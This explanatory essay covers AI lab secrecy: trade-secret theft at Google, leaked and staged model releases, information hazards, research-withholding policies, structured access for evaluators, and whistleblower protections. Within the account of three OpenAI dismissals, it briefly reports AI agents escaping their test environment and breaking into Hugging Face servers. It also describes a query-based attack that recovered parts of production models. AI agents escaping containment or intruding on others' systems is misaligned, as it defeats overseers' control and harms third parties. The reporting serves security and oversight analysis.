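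This gives companies a reason to restrict information even when they doubt that a thief wants it. Nobody can be sure in advance what a judge will consider reasonable, so a cautious lawyer will usually recommend another agreement or a shorter access list. A company may lose its case if it restricts too little, but it faces no comparable legal penalty for restricting too much. But if even trivial documents are marked "confidential", staff may stop taking the label seriously, and a judge might too.

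Trade secret law does not give a company ownership of an idea as a patent does. A competitor may use the same technique if its own researchers discover it or work it out by studying a product they obtained honestly. A lawsuit over an algorithmic insight can therefore easily outlast the advantage it is meant to protect.

### The theft of Google's files by Linwei Ding

Ding, who joined Google in 2019, copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of those chips work together as one supercomputer. The files described how to build and run the systems for training large models, but they were not model weights.

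The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* reported that prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of trade-secret theft, involving more than 500 files. A new indictment in February 2025 covered more than 1,000 files and contained seven charges of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. By the trial, prosecutors described the material as more than 2,000 pages, which Ding had uploaded to a personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*.

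An egress limit would not have stopped Ding. At 3,000 characters a page, 2,000 pages of text come to six megabytes, which takes 48 seconds to send at one megabit per second, and he spread his uploads over nearly a year. Even if diagrams and formatting made the real files a hundred times larger, they would have been a tiny part of an engineer's normal traffic.

Google did not discover these uploads until January 2024, more than 19 months after they began. According to the first indictment, the company had noticed in December 2023 that Ding had uploaded other files, and an investigator questioned him. Ding said he wanted them as evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted all the company's confidential information in his possession. He did not mention the hundreds of files he had taken earlier.

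Google looked further only after it learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese AI company. It then suspended his access, searched the history of his network activity and found the earlier uploads. The logs had recorded the uploads, but nobody had recognised them as theft. If Google had erased the logs after a year, it would have lost the records of the first seven months of uploads.

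Door logs made it appear that Ding was at a Google building in the United States on days in December 2023 when he was in China. Camera footage showed that another employee had scanned his badge for him.

In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on all 14 counts, according to *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted Ding of economic espionage but upheld the convictions for trade-secret theft, which carry up to ten years in prison for each count, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found too little evidence that Ding had intentionally worked with the Chinese government, according to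 Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

The logs could show what Ding uploaded and when, but not whom he wanted to help. If a thief the judge described as disorganised could copy files from Google for almost a year without being caught, a careful one might evade monitoring for longer.

The US government continued to treat the case as a matter of national security. In October 2026 it imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding was appealing his remaining convictions at the time (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

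## Withholding research and showing secrets without giving copies

Egress limits and access logs protect information that an organisation wants to keep inside. But AI organisations also share information on purpose, for example when they publish a paper or let an outsider study a model. Anyone who receives a copy can repost it, so an organisation can rarely take the information back, or even limit it to the people it chose.

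### Why limited releases rarely stay limited

Meta offered its LLaMA weights only to approved researchers, but they were on a public message board within about a week. In 2022, Stability AI first let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on the company's servers and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

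In January 2024 a 70-billion-parameter model leaked from the French company Mistral. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish wrote that Mistral had apparently shared the full model with a few other companies, and that an employee of one of them posted it. Mistral's chief executive responded by suggesting that the poster credit the company.

An organisation that holds back a result can still publish it next year, whereas one that has published can't withdraw it. This makes waiting attractive if a few months of study might show whether the result is dangerous. Let p be the chance that it is, H the harm it would then do, B the benefit people lose during the delay, and q the chance that somebody else publishes the same thing in the meantime. If the study would reliably reveal the danger, waiting is worthwhile when:

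p × (1 − q) × H > B

If p is 10 percent and nobody else is close, the possible harm has to be more than ten times the lost benefit to justify withholding the research. If there is an even chance that a competitor publishes first, it has to be more than twenty times. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the formula shows why groups that agree about the danger may still disagree about secrecy if they have different views of how soon others will catch up.

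### Bostrom's account of information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this kind of danger an information hazard. In *Information Hazards* (2011), he defined it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. He described many types, of which three matter most here.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus or the blueprint of a hydrogen bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all a capable developer needs. For example, knowing that a nuclear bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone will succeed in building one. An attention hazard comes from pointing out which information matters, even if it is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, and public debate about the most harmful ones shortens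 the search.

Cheap copying has increased data hazards much more than idea hazards, since ideas never needed much storage. Its effect on attention hazards is mixed. People need more help to find the dangerous documents among billions of public ones, but language models now provide some of that help. Staying quiet about a dangerous public document therefore gives less protection than it did in 2011.

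Hiding information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Anthropic and OpenAI took a similar risk in December 2026 when they announced that they had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography but withheld the details, because other researchers now know that there is something to find.

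Bostrom also suggested that a leader's secrets might leak faster as its lead grows. If a country can keep only about one generation of weapons secret, inventing new generations more quickly speeds up both sides without lengthening its lead. He was writing about armies, but an AI company that expects its methods to leak within months faces much the same problem.

Bostrom did not call for more secrecy, because he thought the best response is often to do nothing when the benefits of the information outweigh the harm. A group can also choose not to research a dangerous question, or it can publish more if the problem is half-understood information. Bostrom quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that people with access to secrets gain status from them and so have a personal reason to defend secrecy. Bostrom's categories help people notice a risk, but he did not try to measure how common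 or serious each kind is. Almost any discovery fits at least one category, so an organisation that withheld everything that fits would publish very little.

### What the Smyth Report gave away

In August 1945, within a week of bombing Hiroshima, the US government published a history of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry Smyth. General Groves, who had strictly compartmentalised the project, supported the publication. Officials believed that citizens of a democracy should know about nuclear weapons, and expected the Soviet Union to learn most of the contents anyway. The report also set a clear limit for the project's many thousands of former workers, who could discuss only what was in it.

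Smyth described the methods for separating uranium and the huge scale of the work, but left out how to design the plutonium bomb. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), the historian Michael Gordin wrote that Soviet planners used the report as a checklist of problems to solve and as a textbook for thousands of new engineers. Groves had assumed the most technical details were the most valuable. His critics thought a general outline would save a rival more time because it showed which routes worked, and Gordin judged the critics to be closer to the truth. In Bostrom's terms, Groves had guarded against data hazards but underestimated idea hazards.

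One attempt to remove a secret from the report drew attention to it. The government's first printing mentioned that a by-product could "poison" a reactor and stop it working, but the later Princeton edition left this out. The Russian translation included it, so somebody had evidently compared the two versions and noticed what the Americans wanted to hide.

The Smyth Report is an imperfect test of partial disclosure, because Soviet spies supplied many of the details it left out. Without those details, the outline would have been less useful to the Soviets. The report did achieve the government's aim of informing the public.

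### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but published only a small version. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others or send spam. The company admitted that some researchers could reproduce the full model, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish.

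OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) described how four outside institutions studied the larger versions before their public release. OpenAI gave these partners the model under a legal agreement, let them query it through a secure interface, or did both.

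At four bytes a parameter, the full model takes up about six gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory card, so its size did not protect it from being copied. Others were held back by the cost and difficulty of training their own, but this obstacle soon proved small. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, by August the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. OpenAI noted that nobody had yet publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size.

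Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did so within days, with no previous experience of language modelling. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, reports that they adapted another group's code, gathered a similar collection of web pages and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI had said little about how it cleaned its data, so they had to guess, but their model did about as well as OpenAI's on most of the tests they tried. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also made a version and intended to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

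OpenAI's secrecy therefore delayed public access to a full-size model by about six months. The company used the time partly to compare the versions. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of each version's text, and the average score out of 10 was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the largest. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the small increase between the last two scores made the company more willing to publish the full model.

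By then OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse, although it acknowledged that it could not see everything. It seems more likely that the model was never very dangerous than that the delay helped, since no well-known wave of abuse followed the full release. OpenAI's caution was still reasonable in February, when nobody knew this.

At the time, Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, to which OpenAI belonged, called the staged release a useful experiment, according to MIT Technology Review. But Cohen argued that withholding the model did more to slow research on countermeasures than to prevent replication, because large language models were the best tools for detecting text written by other models.

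Withholding weights also delays others for less time as training becomes cheaper. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, reported spending about $73 to train a model that matched GPT-2, which cost $43,000 to train in 2019. Willison (2026) quotes his estimate that the cost had fallen by a factor of about 2.5 every year. At that rate, a model equivalent to GPT-4, which reportedly cost $78 million to train, would cost $100,000 after a little over seven years. The rate could be quite different for larger models, and some of the savings come from methods that other researchers chose to publish.

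A company can also give away the most useful part of a secret by announcing its success. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* examined how other developers came to build models like OpenAI's GPT-3. It ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the biggest accelerating factor, ahead of donated computing power and free software. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips, but lacked the insight that such models would be so useful. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's weights, but it could hardly sell access to the model without revealing that it worked.

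### Research groups that keep work private by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, went further than OpenAI. MIRI studies alignment, the problem of making very capable AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Its *2018 Update* (2018) announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety.

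MIRI feared that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Nate Soares, its executive director, thought a discovery might resemble interval arithmetic, a way of tracking rounding errors that makes calculations more reliable without making computers any faster. A discovery like that would be safe to share. But it might instead resemble probability theory, which later helped people invent modern machine learning. Soares thought it could take years to learn which kind of discovery MIRI had made, so he favoured long delays before sharing.

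Soares also expected secrecy to speed up the research. People who worried about where an idea might lead avoided thinking about it, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Researchers would also spend less time explaining themselves. He thought outsiders would lose little, because most scientists have little use for half-formed ideas, just as they had little use for the physicist Michael Faraday's notebooks until James Clerk Maxwell turned the ideas in them into equations.

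MIRI expected withholding research to have substantial drawbacks. Outside researchers would give less feedback, promising recruits would be harder to find and assess, and donors would have less of its work to evaluate. It still expected to make progress significantly faster overall.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the non-public project Soares had been most excited about had "largely failed". He and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky lost hope in it partly because the work was moving too slowly. Soares didn't know whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory, and he didn't list secrecy as a possible cause.

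This result doesn't show whether the policy helped or hurt, because most ambitious research fails and nobody can say how an open version of the project would have gone. But MIRI had expected secrecy to make the work faster, and gave up partly because progress was slow. Outsiders also can't easily learn from the failure, since they can't examine most of what the researchers tried. MIRI did publish some other work in this period, including new mathematical frameworks for reasoning about agents.

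MIRI's 2024 strategy update prioritised policy and public communication over research. In a comment on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee speaking personally said that an ambitious research push around 2020 had been the right bet, even though it produced essentially nothing. A reader objected that an organisation that withholds most of its work is poorly placed to ask the public for money. The employee replied that fear of helping AI developers was not the main reason MIRI did not publish a complete list of its projects.

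Connor Leahy, who had decided against publishing his copy of GPT-2, later led Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* divides information into three levels. Staff may share secret information only with specific individuals, private information only with a loosely defined group, and public information with anyone. They may say that a confidentiality policy exists and explain why, so they don't have to lie about it.

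The company was mainly worried about speeding up the arrival of AI that could do most human work. A new technical project that might conceivably contribute to this starts as secret, with a written list of everyone who knows about it. A secret project becomes private only if every member and a coordinator, originally Leahy, agree. Publishing a private project requires agreement from all its members and most of a group of trusted outsiders. Anyone who deliberately breaks the rules, including a senior manager, loses their job.

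Conjecture kept these groups small because each extra person adds to the risk of a leak. Even if each of 30 people had a 95 percent chance of keeping all its secrets, the chance that all 30 did would be only 21 percent. Staff were also supposed to share secret and private information by speaking rather than writing whenever possible. This is a sensible response to cheap storage because a conversation leaves no archive for someone to search later, but it also means new colleagues have no written record to read.

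The approvals can slow research. An early reader of the policy warned that project members might have to wait while a busy coordinator decided whom they could consult. Conjecture recognised that keeping secrets could isolate employees, many of whom socialised mainly with colleagues, and that an unhappy employee might be more likely to leak.

### Are AI companies publishing less?

OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing. In March 2023 it released a 98-page report on GPT-4 that gave no details of the model's size, training data, computing power or training method. The report cited both competition and safety as reasons, according to an account that quotes The Verge, but nobody outside the company could tell how much each had influenced the decision.

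The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is the broadest comparison of companies' openness. It scores each company out of 100 on what it discloses about its main model, including the training data, computing power, risks and use. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in December 2025. IBM scored 95 that year, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

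Changes in the index may explain part of the fall. For 2025 the researchers revised their questions and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the averages are not directly comparable. The index also measures what companies reveal about their products, not how much research they publish. DeepSeek, for instance, lets anyone download its weights but says much less about its training data.

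In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with seven current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had made its reviews of research papers stricter. The company had introduced a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI, and researchers had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One researcher could not imagine the company publishing something like the transformer today, as Google did in 2017.

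Some of the reported decisions had little to do with danger. The newspaper's sources said the company was reluctant to publish results that might make its Gemini models look worse than their rivals. A person close to Google DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year, and that the new process spared researchers from working on papers it would never approve. Both accounts could be true, since a company can hold back the few papers that would help competitors most and still publish as many as before, so counting papers would not reveal the change.

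### The copy problem

An organisation that publishes less can still let selected outsiders check its claims. But once it shares information with them, it can no longer control how they use it. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Andrew Trask et al., 2020) calls this the copy problem. For example, an evaluator who receives a model's weights to test for one danger can also use them for anything else, or give them to someone else.

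Trask and co-authors argued that nobody can solve the copy problem, but that people can reduce the problems that make it worse. One is bundling, or having to share more than the other person needs. A customer who shows a driving licence to prove they are over 18 also reveals their name and address. An AI company that hands over its weights so that someone can test whether the model will help design a poison likewise hands over all the model's other capabilities.

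Structured access lets an outsider use or inspect something under set conditions without receiving a copy. Evaluators may also have secrets to protect, such as test questions. If they send the questions to the company being evaluated, it could train a model on them, and high scores would then be weak evidence of the model's ability.

| Method | What an evaluator can check | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
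| Remote queries | How the model answers, and sometimes how likely each answer is | The evaluator's questions, and some facts about the model's design |
| Secure reading room | Weights, internal calculations and confidential documents | Whatever the evaluator remembers |
| Protected computing | Results of tests that both sides agreed on in advance | Whatever the results reveal, and more if the hardware fails |

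### Remote queries

With remote queries, the model stays on the company's computers and the evaluator sends it questions. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several depths of access. In black-box access, the evaluator sees only the model's answers and sometimes its reasoning. The company can also offer a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, which helps the evaluator find out what the model can do.

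An evaluator who sees only a model's answers can miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has a 90 percent chance of never seeing it. Under grey-box access, the company also reveals some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. The evaluator can then supply the dangerous answer and multiply the probabilities of its words to calculate how likely the model is to write it. This works only for wordings the evaluator thinks of, but it doesn't require asking the model many times.

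Outsiders can also use the probabilities to learn how the company built the model. Before choosing a word, a language model summarises the text so far as a list of numbers. The length of this list is called the hidden dimension. The model then multiplies the list by a fixed table to get a score for each of tens of thousands of possible words. If the hidden dimension is 2,048, every set of scores is a mixture of the same 2,048 patterns. Someone who collects many sets will find at most 2,048 that are independent, and can calculate the rest from those. They can therefore find the hidden dimension by counting the independent sets.

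Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) to recover the final tables of two older OpenAI models for less than $20. They also found the models' hidden dimensions, 1,024 and 2,048. The final table is a small part of a model, and an attacker cannot obtain the rest of the weights this way, but OpenAI had intended to keep even these facts secret.

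### Secure reading rooms

Volkov and colleagues considered remote queries too weak for a good audit, because many methods for finding hidden behaviour require access to the model's internal calculations or the ability to train it further. They proposed letting auditors do this work in the kind of guarded, shielded room that governments use for classified material, where visitors can't take phones, drives or paper in or out.

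Inside a secure room, an auditor could have complete access to the weights and investigate anything surprising. The same kind of room works for confidential documents, such as a description of the training data or the results of the company's own tests.

The room makes it very hard to steal a large file. Someone who smuggled in a camera would need more than 11 years to photograph V4 Pro's 890 gigabytes of weights from a screen, taking one photograph a second, day and night, with two characters for each byte and 5,000 characters on every screen. But one photograph might be enough to capture an algorithmic insight, and an auditor with a good memory could remember it without a camera. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who work for several companies could also pass on knowledge without meaning to.

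A cheaper alternative is a locked-down laptop that connects only to the company's research system and has no working ports for drives or printers. The auditor can read the information on screen but can't easily copy it in bulk. Outside a guarded room, though, nothing stops them from photographing the screen with a phone.

Volkov and colleagues thought reading rooms could be good value in universities and in cities with many AI companies, but did not calculate the cost. They also left open whether working in one would reduce an auditor's productivity by 20 percent or by a factor of ten, a difference that matters a good deal when an evaluator has only a week.

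### Protected computing

Protected computing lets an evaluator test a company's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. The company encrypts its model and the evaluator encrypts the test questions. They use a chip with protected memory, the kind companies already want for guarding weights. Before handing over their keys, both sides check a signed statement from the chip that identifies the program it is running. The chip then decrypts the model and questions inside a secure enclave, runs the test and releases only the result.

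A single score from 0 to 1,000 contains about ten bits of information, far too little to carry the weights out. A hundred such scores contain about 1,000 bits, which could reveal a few facts about the model if somebody had designed the test to extract them. Both sides should therefore inspect the program and limit how often it runs. The enclave can also calculate a short code from the model file. If the company later sells a different model, that model's code will not match, although the evaluator needs a trustworthy way to obtain the second code.

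The evaluator's main limitation is having to decide in advance what to test. An auditor in a reading room who notices something odd can look further straight away, while one using an enclave must write another program and get the company to approve it. The chips' uncertain resistance to physical attacks is also a problem here. Charnock and colleagues add that secure enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time, and that such tools probably need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them for very large models.

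An evaluation could combine the methods, using remote queries for most of the work, an enclave for secret questions and a few days in a reading room for whatever remains unexplained. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves room for this, since it calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access with little background information might be enough for a minor update. For a model with much greater abilities than its predecessors, they suggest access to the weights and comprehensive information about how the company trained and tested it.

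## What tighter secrecy costs

Controls that stop thieves usually also hinder people who need the information for honest work. An engineer may have to wait days to read a file, and an evaluator may spend part of a one-week visit getting into a reading room. Other harms are harder to see, such as when an employee decides not to give a warning.

### Slower research and missed mistakes

Compartments reduce the number of people who can leak a training recipe, but also the number who can spot a mistake in it. Suppose each reader has a 2 percent chance of noticing an error in the recipe. If all 120 people on a project can read it, the chance that at least one notices is 91 percent. If only the 20 people in one compartment can read it, the chance is 33 percent. These numbers match the earlier ones for leaks because the formula is the same. A company can make up some of the loss by choosing readers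 well, since one expert with a 50 percent chance of spotting the error is more likely to catch it than 20 colleagues who glance at the recipe.

Teams that cannot see each other's code also repeat work. If six teams each spend two weeks fixing the same fault in their data software, the company pays for twelve weeks of work instead of two.

Some of the better evidence about the harm secrecy does comes from patents. During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered the inventors behind about 11,000 patent applications to keep their inventions secret. The economist Daniel Gross found in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019) that the orders kept sensitive technology out of public view, but also made inventions harder to sell and harder for others to build on. Companies shifted their patenting away from the affected fields until at least 1960, although the government had lifted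 nearly all the orders by the end of the war. Gross studied secrecy across a whole economy, whereas inside one company, a manager who can see several teams has a better chance of noticing duplicated work.

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, considered lost speed a bigger burden on AI companies than the cost of security staff or equipment. He thought no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest rival, and wrote that a company could not accept a measure that halved its speed or annoyed researchers so much that they left for a competitor. Most single measures are far less disruptive, so companies add them gradually.

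Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders can't sacrifice velocity for security, and that they put speed ahead of being secure "even from our greatest national adversaries". AsiaOne reported that some employees who took security concerns to OpenAI's leaders and board concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. But one unnamed person told Reuters that OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August. If that is true, its leaders will give up some speed when they are worried enough.

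RAND judged that the lower of its five security levels place little burden on everyday work. A two-step login takes seconds, and at level 2 the fictional Dr Chen only had to ask her manager. The larger burdens come from formal compartments, isolated buildings and limits on who can work there.

If every American AI company accepted the 10 percent slowdown in Aschenbrenner's example, the country would lose 2.4 months of progress over two years. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months. The United States would gain if the precautions prevented thefts that would have cut this lead by more than 2.4 months. A 50 percent slowdown would set the country back 12 months, which is more than the whole lead.

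### Assange's argument about fear of leaks

Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, thought that secrecy could damage a group's ability to think. In two essays from late 2006, *State and Terrorist Conspiracies* and *Conspiracy as Governance*, he described a secretive group as a kind of computer. Its members gather information about the world, pass it to one another and act on the result. He pictured the members as nails in a board, joined by twine where they communicate, with heavier twine for more important links. An opponent can weaken the group by cutting the twine, without removing any nails.

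In a blog post at the end of that year, Assange explained how leaks could do the cutting. Leaders who fear a leak tell fewer people what is going on and avoid efficient ways of communicating. Assange called the resulting loss a "secrecy tax". The group then understands its situation less well and adapts badly to change. On this account, much of the harm comes from the group's reaction, so the leaked document itself doesn't have to be very damaging.

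Without compartments, any two people on the 120-person project could talk about the work, which makes 7,140 possible pairs. Splitting them into six separate compartments of 20 leaves 1,140 pairs, 84 percent fewer. Adding five managers who can talk to everyone, including each other, creates 610 more. The real loss is smaller than these figures suggest, since most of the missing pairs would never have had much to discuss.

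There is decent evidence that leaks make organisations restrict communication. After Manning's leaks, the US State Department disconnected its database of diplomatic cables from the military network she had used. The NSA began requiring two people to be present for some of its system administrators' work after Snowden's leaks.

It is much less clear that such restrictions made either agency think less well. The 9/11 Commission found that the CIA knew in early 2000 that a future hijacker had flown to Los Angeles, but did not tell the FBI. This supports Assange's point that a group can miss a danger when its members don't share what they know. But the barriers between the two agencies came more from law and bureaucracy than from fear of leaks.

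Assange's further assumption that leaks do the most harm to unjust groups, because they have more to hide and more enemies, is doubtful. A dictatorship can imprison leakers and threaten their families, while a more open organisation may leak because its staff aren't afraid. Honest groups can also have good reasons to accept the burdens of secrecy, such as protecting users' medical conversations or the details of a weakness in widely used encryption. WikiLeaks itself feared leaks enough to draw up a confidentiality agreement with a £12 million penalty, which the New Statesman published in 2011.

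MIRI expected secrecy to have the opposite effect, because its researchers reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Both could be right, since a dozen people who trust one another can speak frankly in private, but a company of several thousand has to restrict what its employees share with each other.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute that began in the summer of 2026 shows most clearly how tighter secrecy harms safety research. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three members of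 its safety staff.

Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation. Mikita Balesni had also worked on it, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. The Wall Street Journal reported their departure on 1 October. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the three had allegedly given company information, some of it about how OpenAI builds its systems, to an outside group that tests AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information*). The BBC reported that the information included an external organisation's analysis of OpenAI's models (Information Age, 2026, *OpenAI researchers fired after sharing ‘sensitive’ safety data*). OpenAI did not name the group.

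A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. In accompanying posts, each described a different reason for being dismissed.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he added (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The letter says that OpenAI was still writing its policies during the investigation, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood.

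Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He had been trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable, meaning that people can still follow their reasoning and catch them misbehaving. Korbak and colleagues wrote that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

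The reason OpenAI gave Wang was unrelated to outside groups. It said she had opened an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her access to the account for recruiting and that the IT department had failed to remove it when she asked. The executive's messages appeared in the same inbox as her own. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

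All three denied giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. They also denied being the source of an article in The Information about a new OpenAI model that was harder to monitor, and pointed out that the article had undermined their own work.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company denied the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told NPR that the three researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, but it did not describe any of the violations. METR declined to comment.

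More details came out at the end of the month. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI had reportedly checked the employees' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. This proves little, because people use disappearing messages to prevent leaks as well as to hide them. Ilya Sutskever used them to prevent a leak when he sent his memo to OpenAI's board. If the messages no longer exist, they can't help the company show what the three shared or help the three clear themselves.

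On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. Citing The New York Times, they also wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face incident that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule.

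Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. OpenAI might have given three different explanations because three people broke three different rules, or because it was looking for excuses. Secrecy makes the dispute harder to settle, because OpenAI might have to reveal a design detail to prove that someone else had revealed it. If the three did pass on such details without permission, the company had a legitimate complaint, even if METR or Redwood would never have misused the details.

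Whichever side is right, the dismissals could discourage other staff from telling evaluators more than they have to, because an employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't be sure how to avoid doing the same. The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups, which would take little effort. The company said it agreed with their recommendations and still intended to bring in outside evaluators. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Evaluators who can inspect records under agreed conditions have less need to talk privately with engineers.

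In 2024 OpenAI dismissed the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Silicon UK reported that it was unclear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner is one of the best-known advocates of stricter secrecy, and the blogger thezvi summarised his side of the story in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner said that he had written a memo criticising the company's security and, after a serious incident, shared it with the board. He said that OpenAI reprimanded him for this and later fired him over a document that contained nothing confidential. OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

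Secrecy can also discourage safety researchers from publishing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on the risks of very capable AI, according to Fortune (2024). He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. This is one former employee's impression, and OpenAI did not comment on it.

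### What the law protects

Kokotajlo also put nearly $2 million of OpenAI shares at risk by refusing to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after journalists wrote about it, but the law had offered him little protection, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity, but many of the risks that worried them were not illegal.

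The United States has no single whistleblower law. These are some of the main ones that bear on AI companies.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Protection Act (federal) | Most federal government employees | Breaches of the law, serious mismanagement, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (federal) | Staff of companies listed on a stock exchange | Fraud, especially against shareholders |
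| Labor Code section 1102.5 (California) | Employees in general | Suspected breaches of the law |
| SB 53 (California) | Staff at developers of the most advanced models whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks | A specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of SB 53 itself |

SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A covered employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that such a danger exists to report it, and the company may not use a contract to stop them. The largest developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company.

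SB 53 doesn't protect an engineer who notices a danger but has no responsibility for safety. It also covers reports only to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with the power to act, so it doesn't protect an employee who takes the same information to METR or a newspaper.

Federal trade-secret law contains a similar exception. Someone who confidentially gives a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected breach of the law, is not liable for revealing it. But a model can be dangerous without any breach of the law, and the exception doesn't cover someone who reveals a trade secret to report only that danger.

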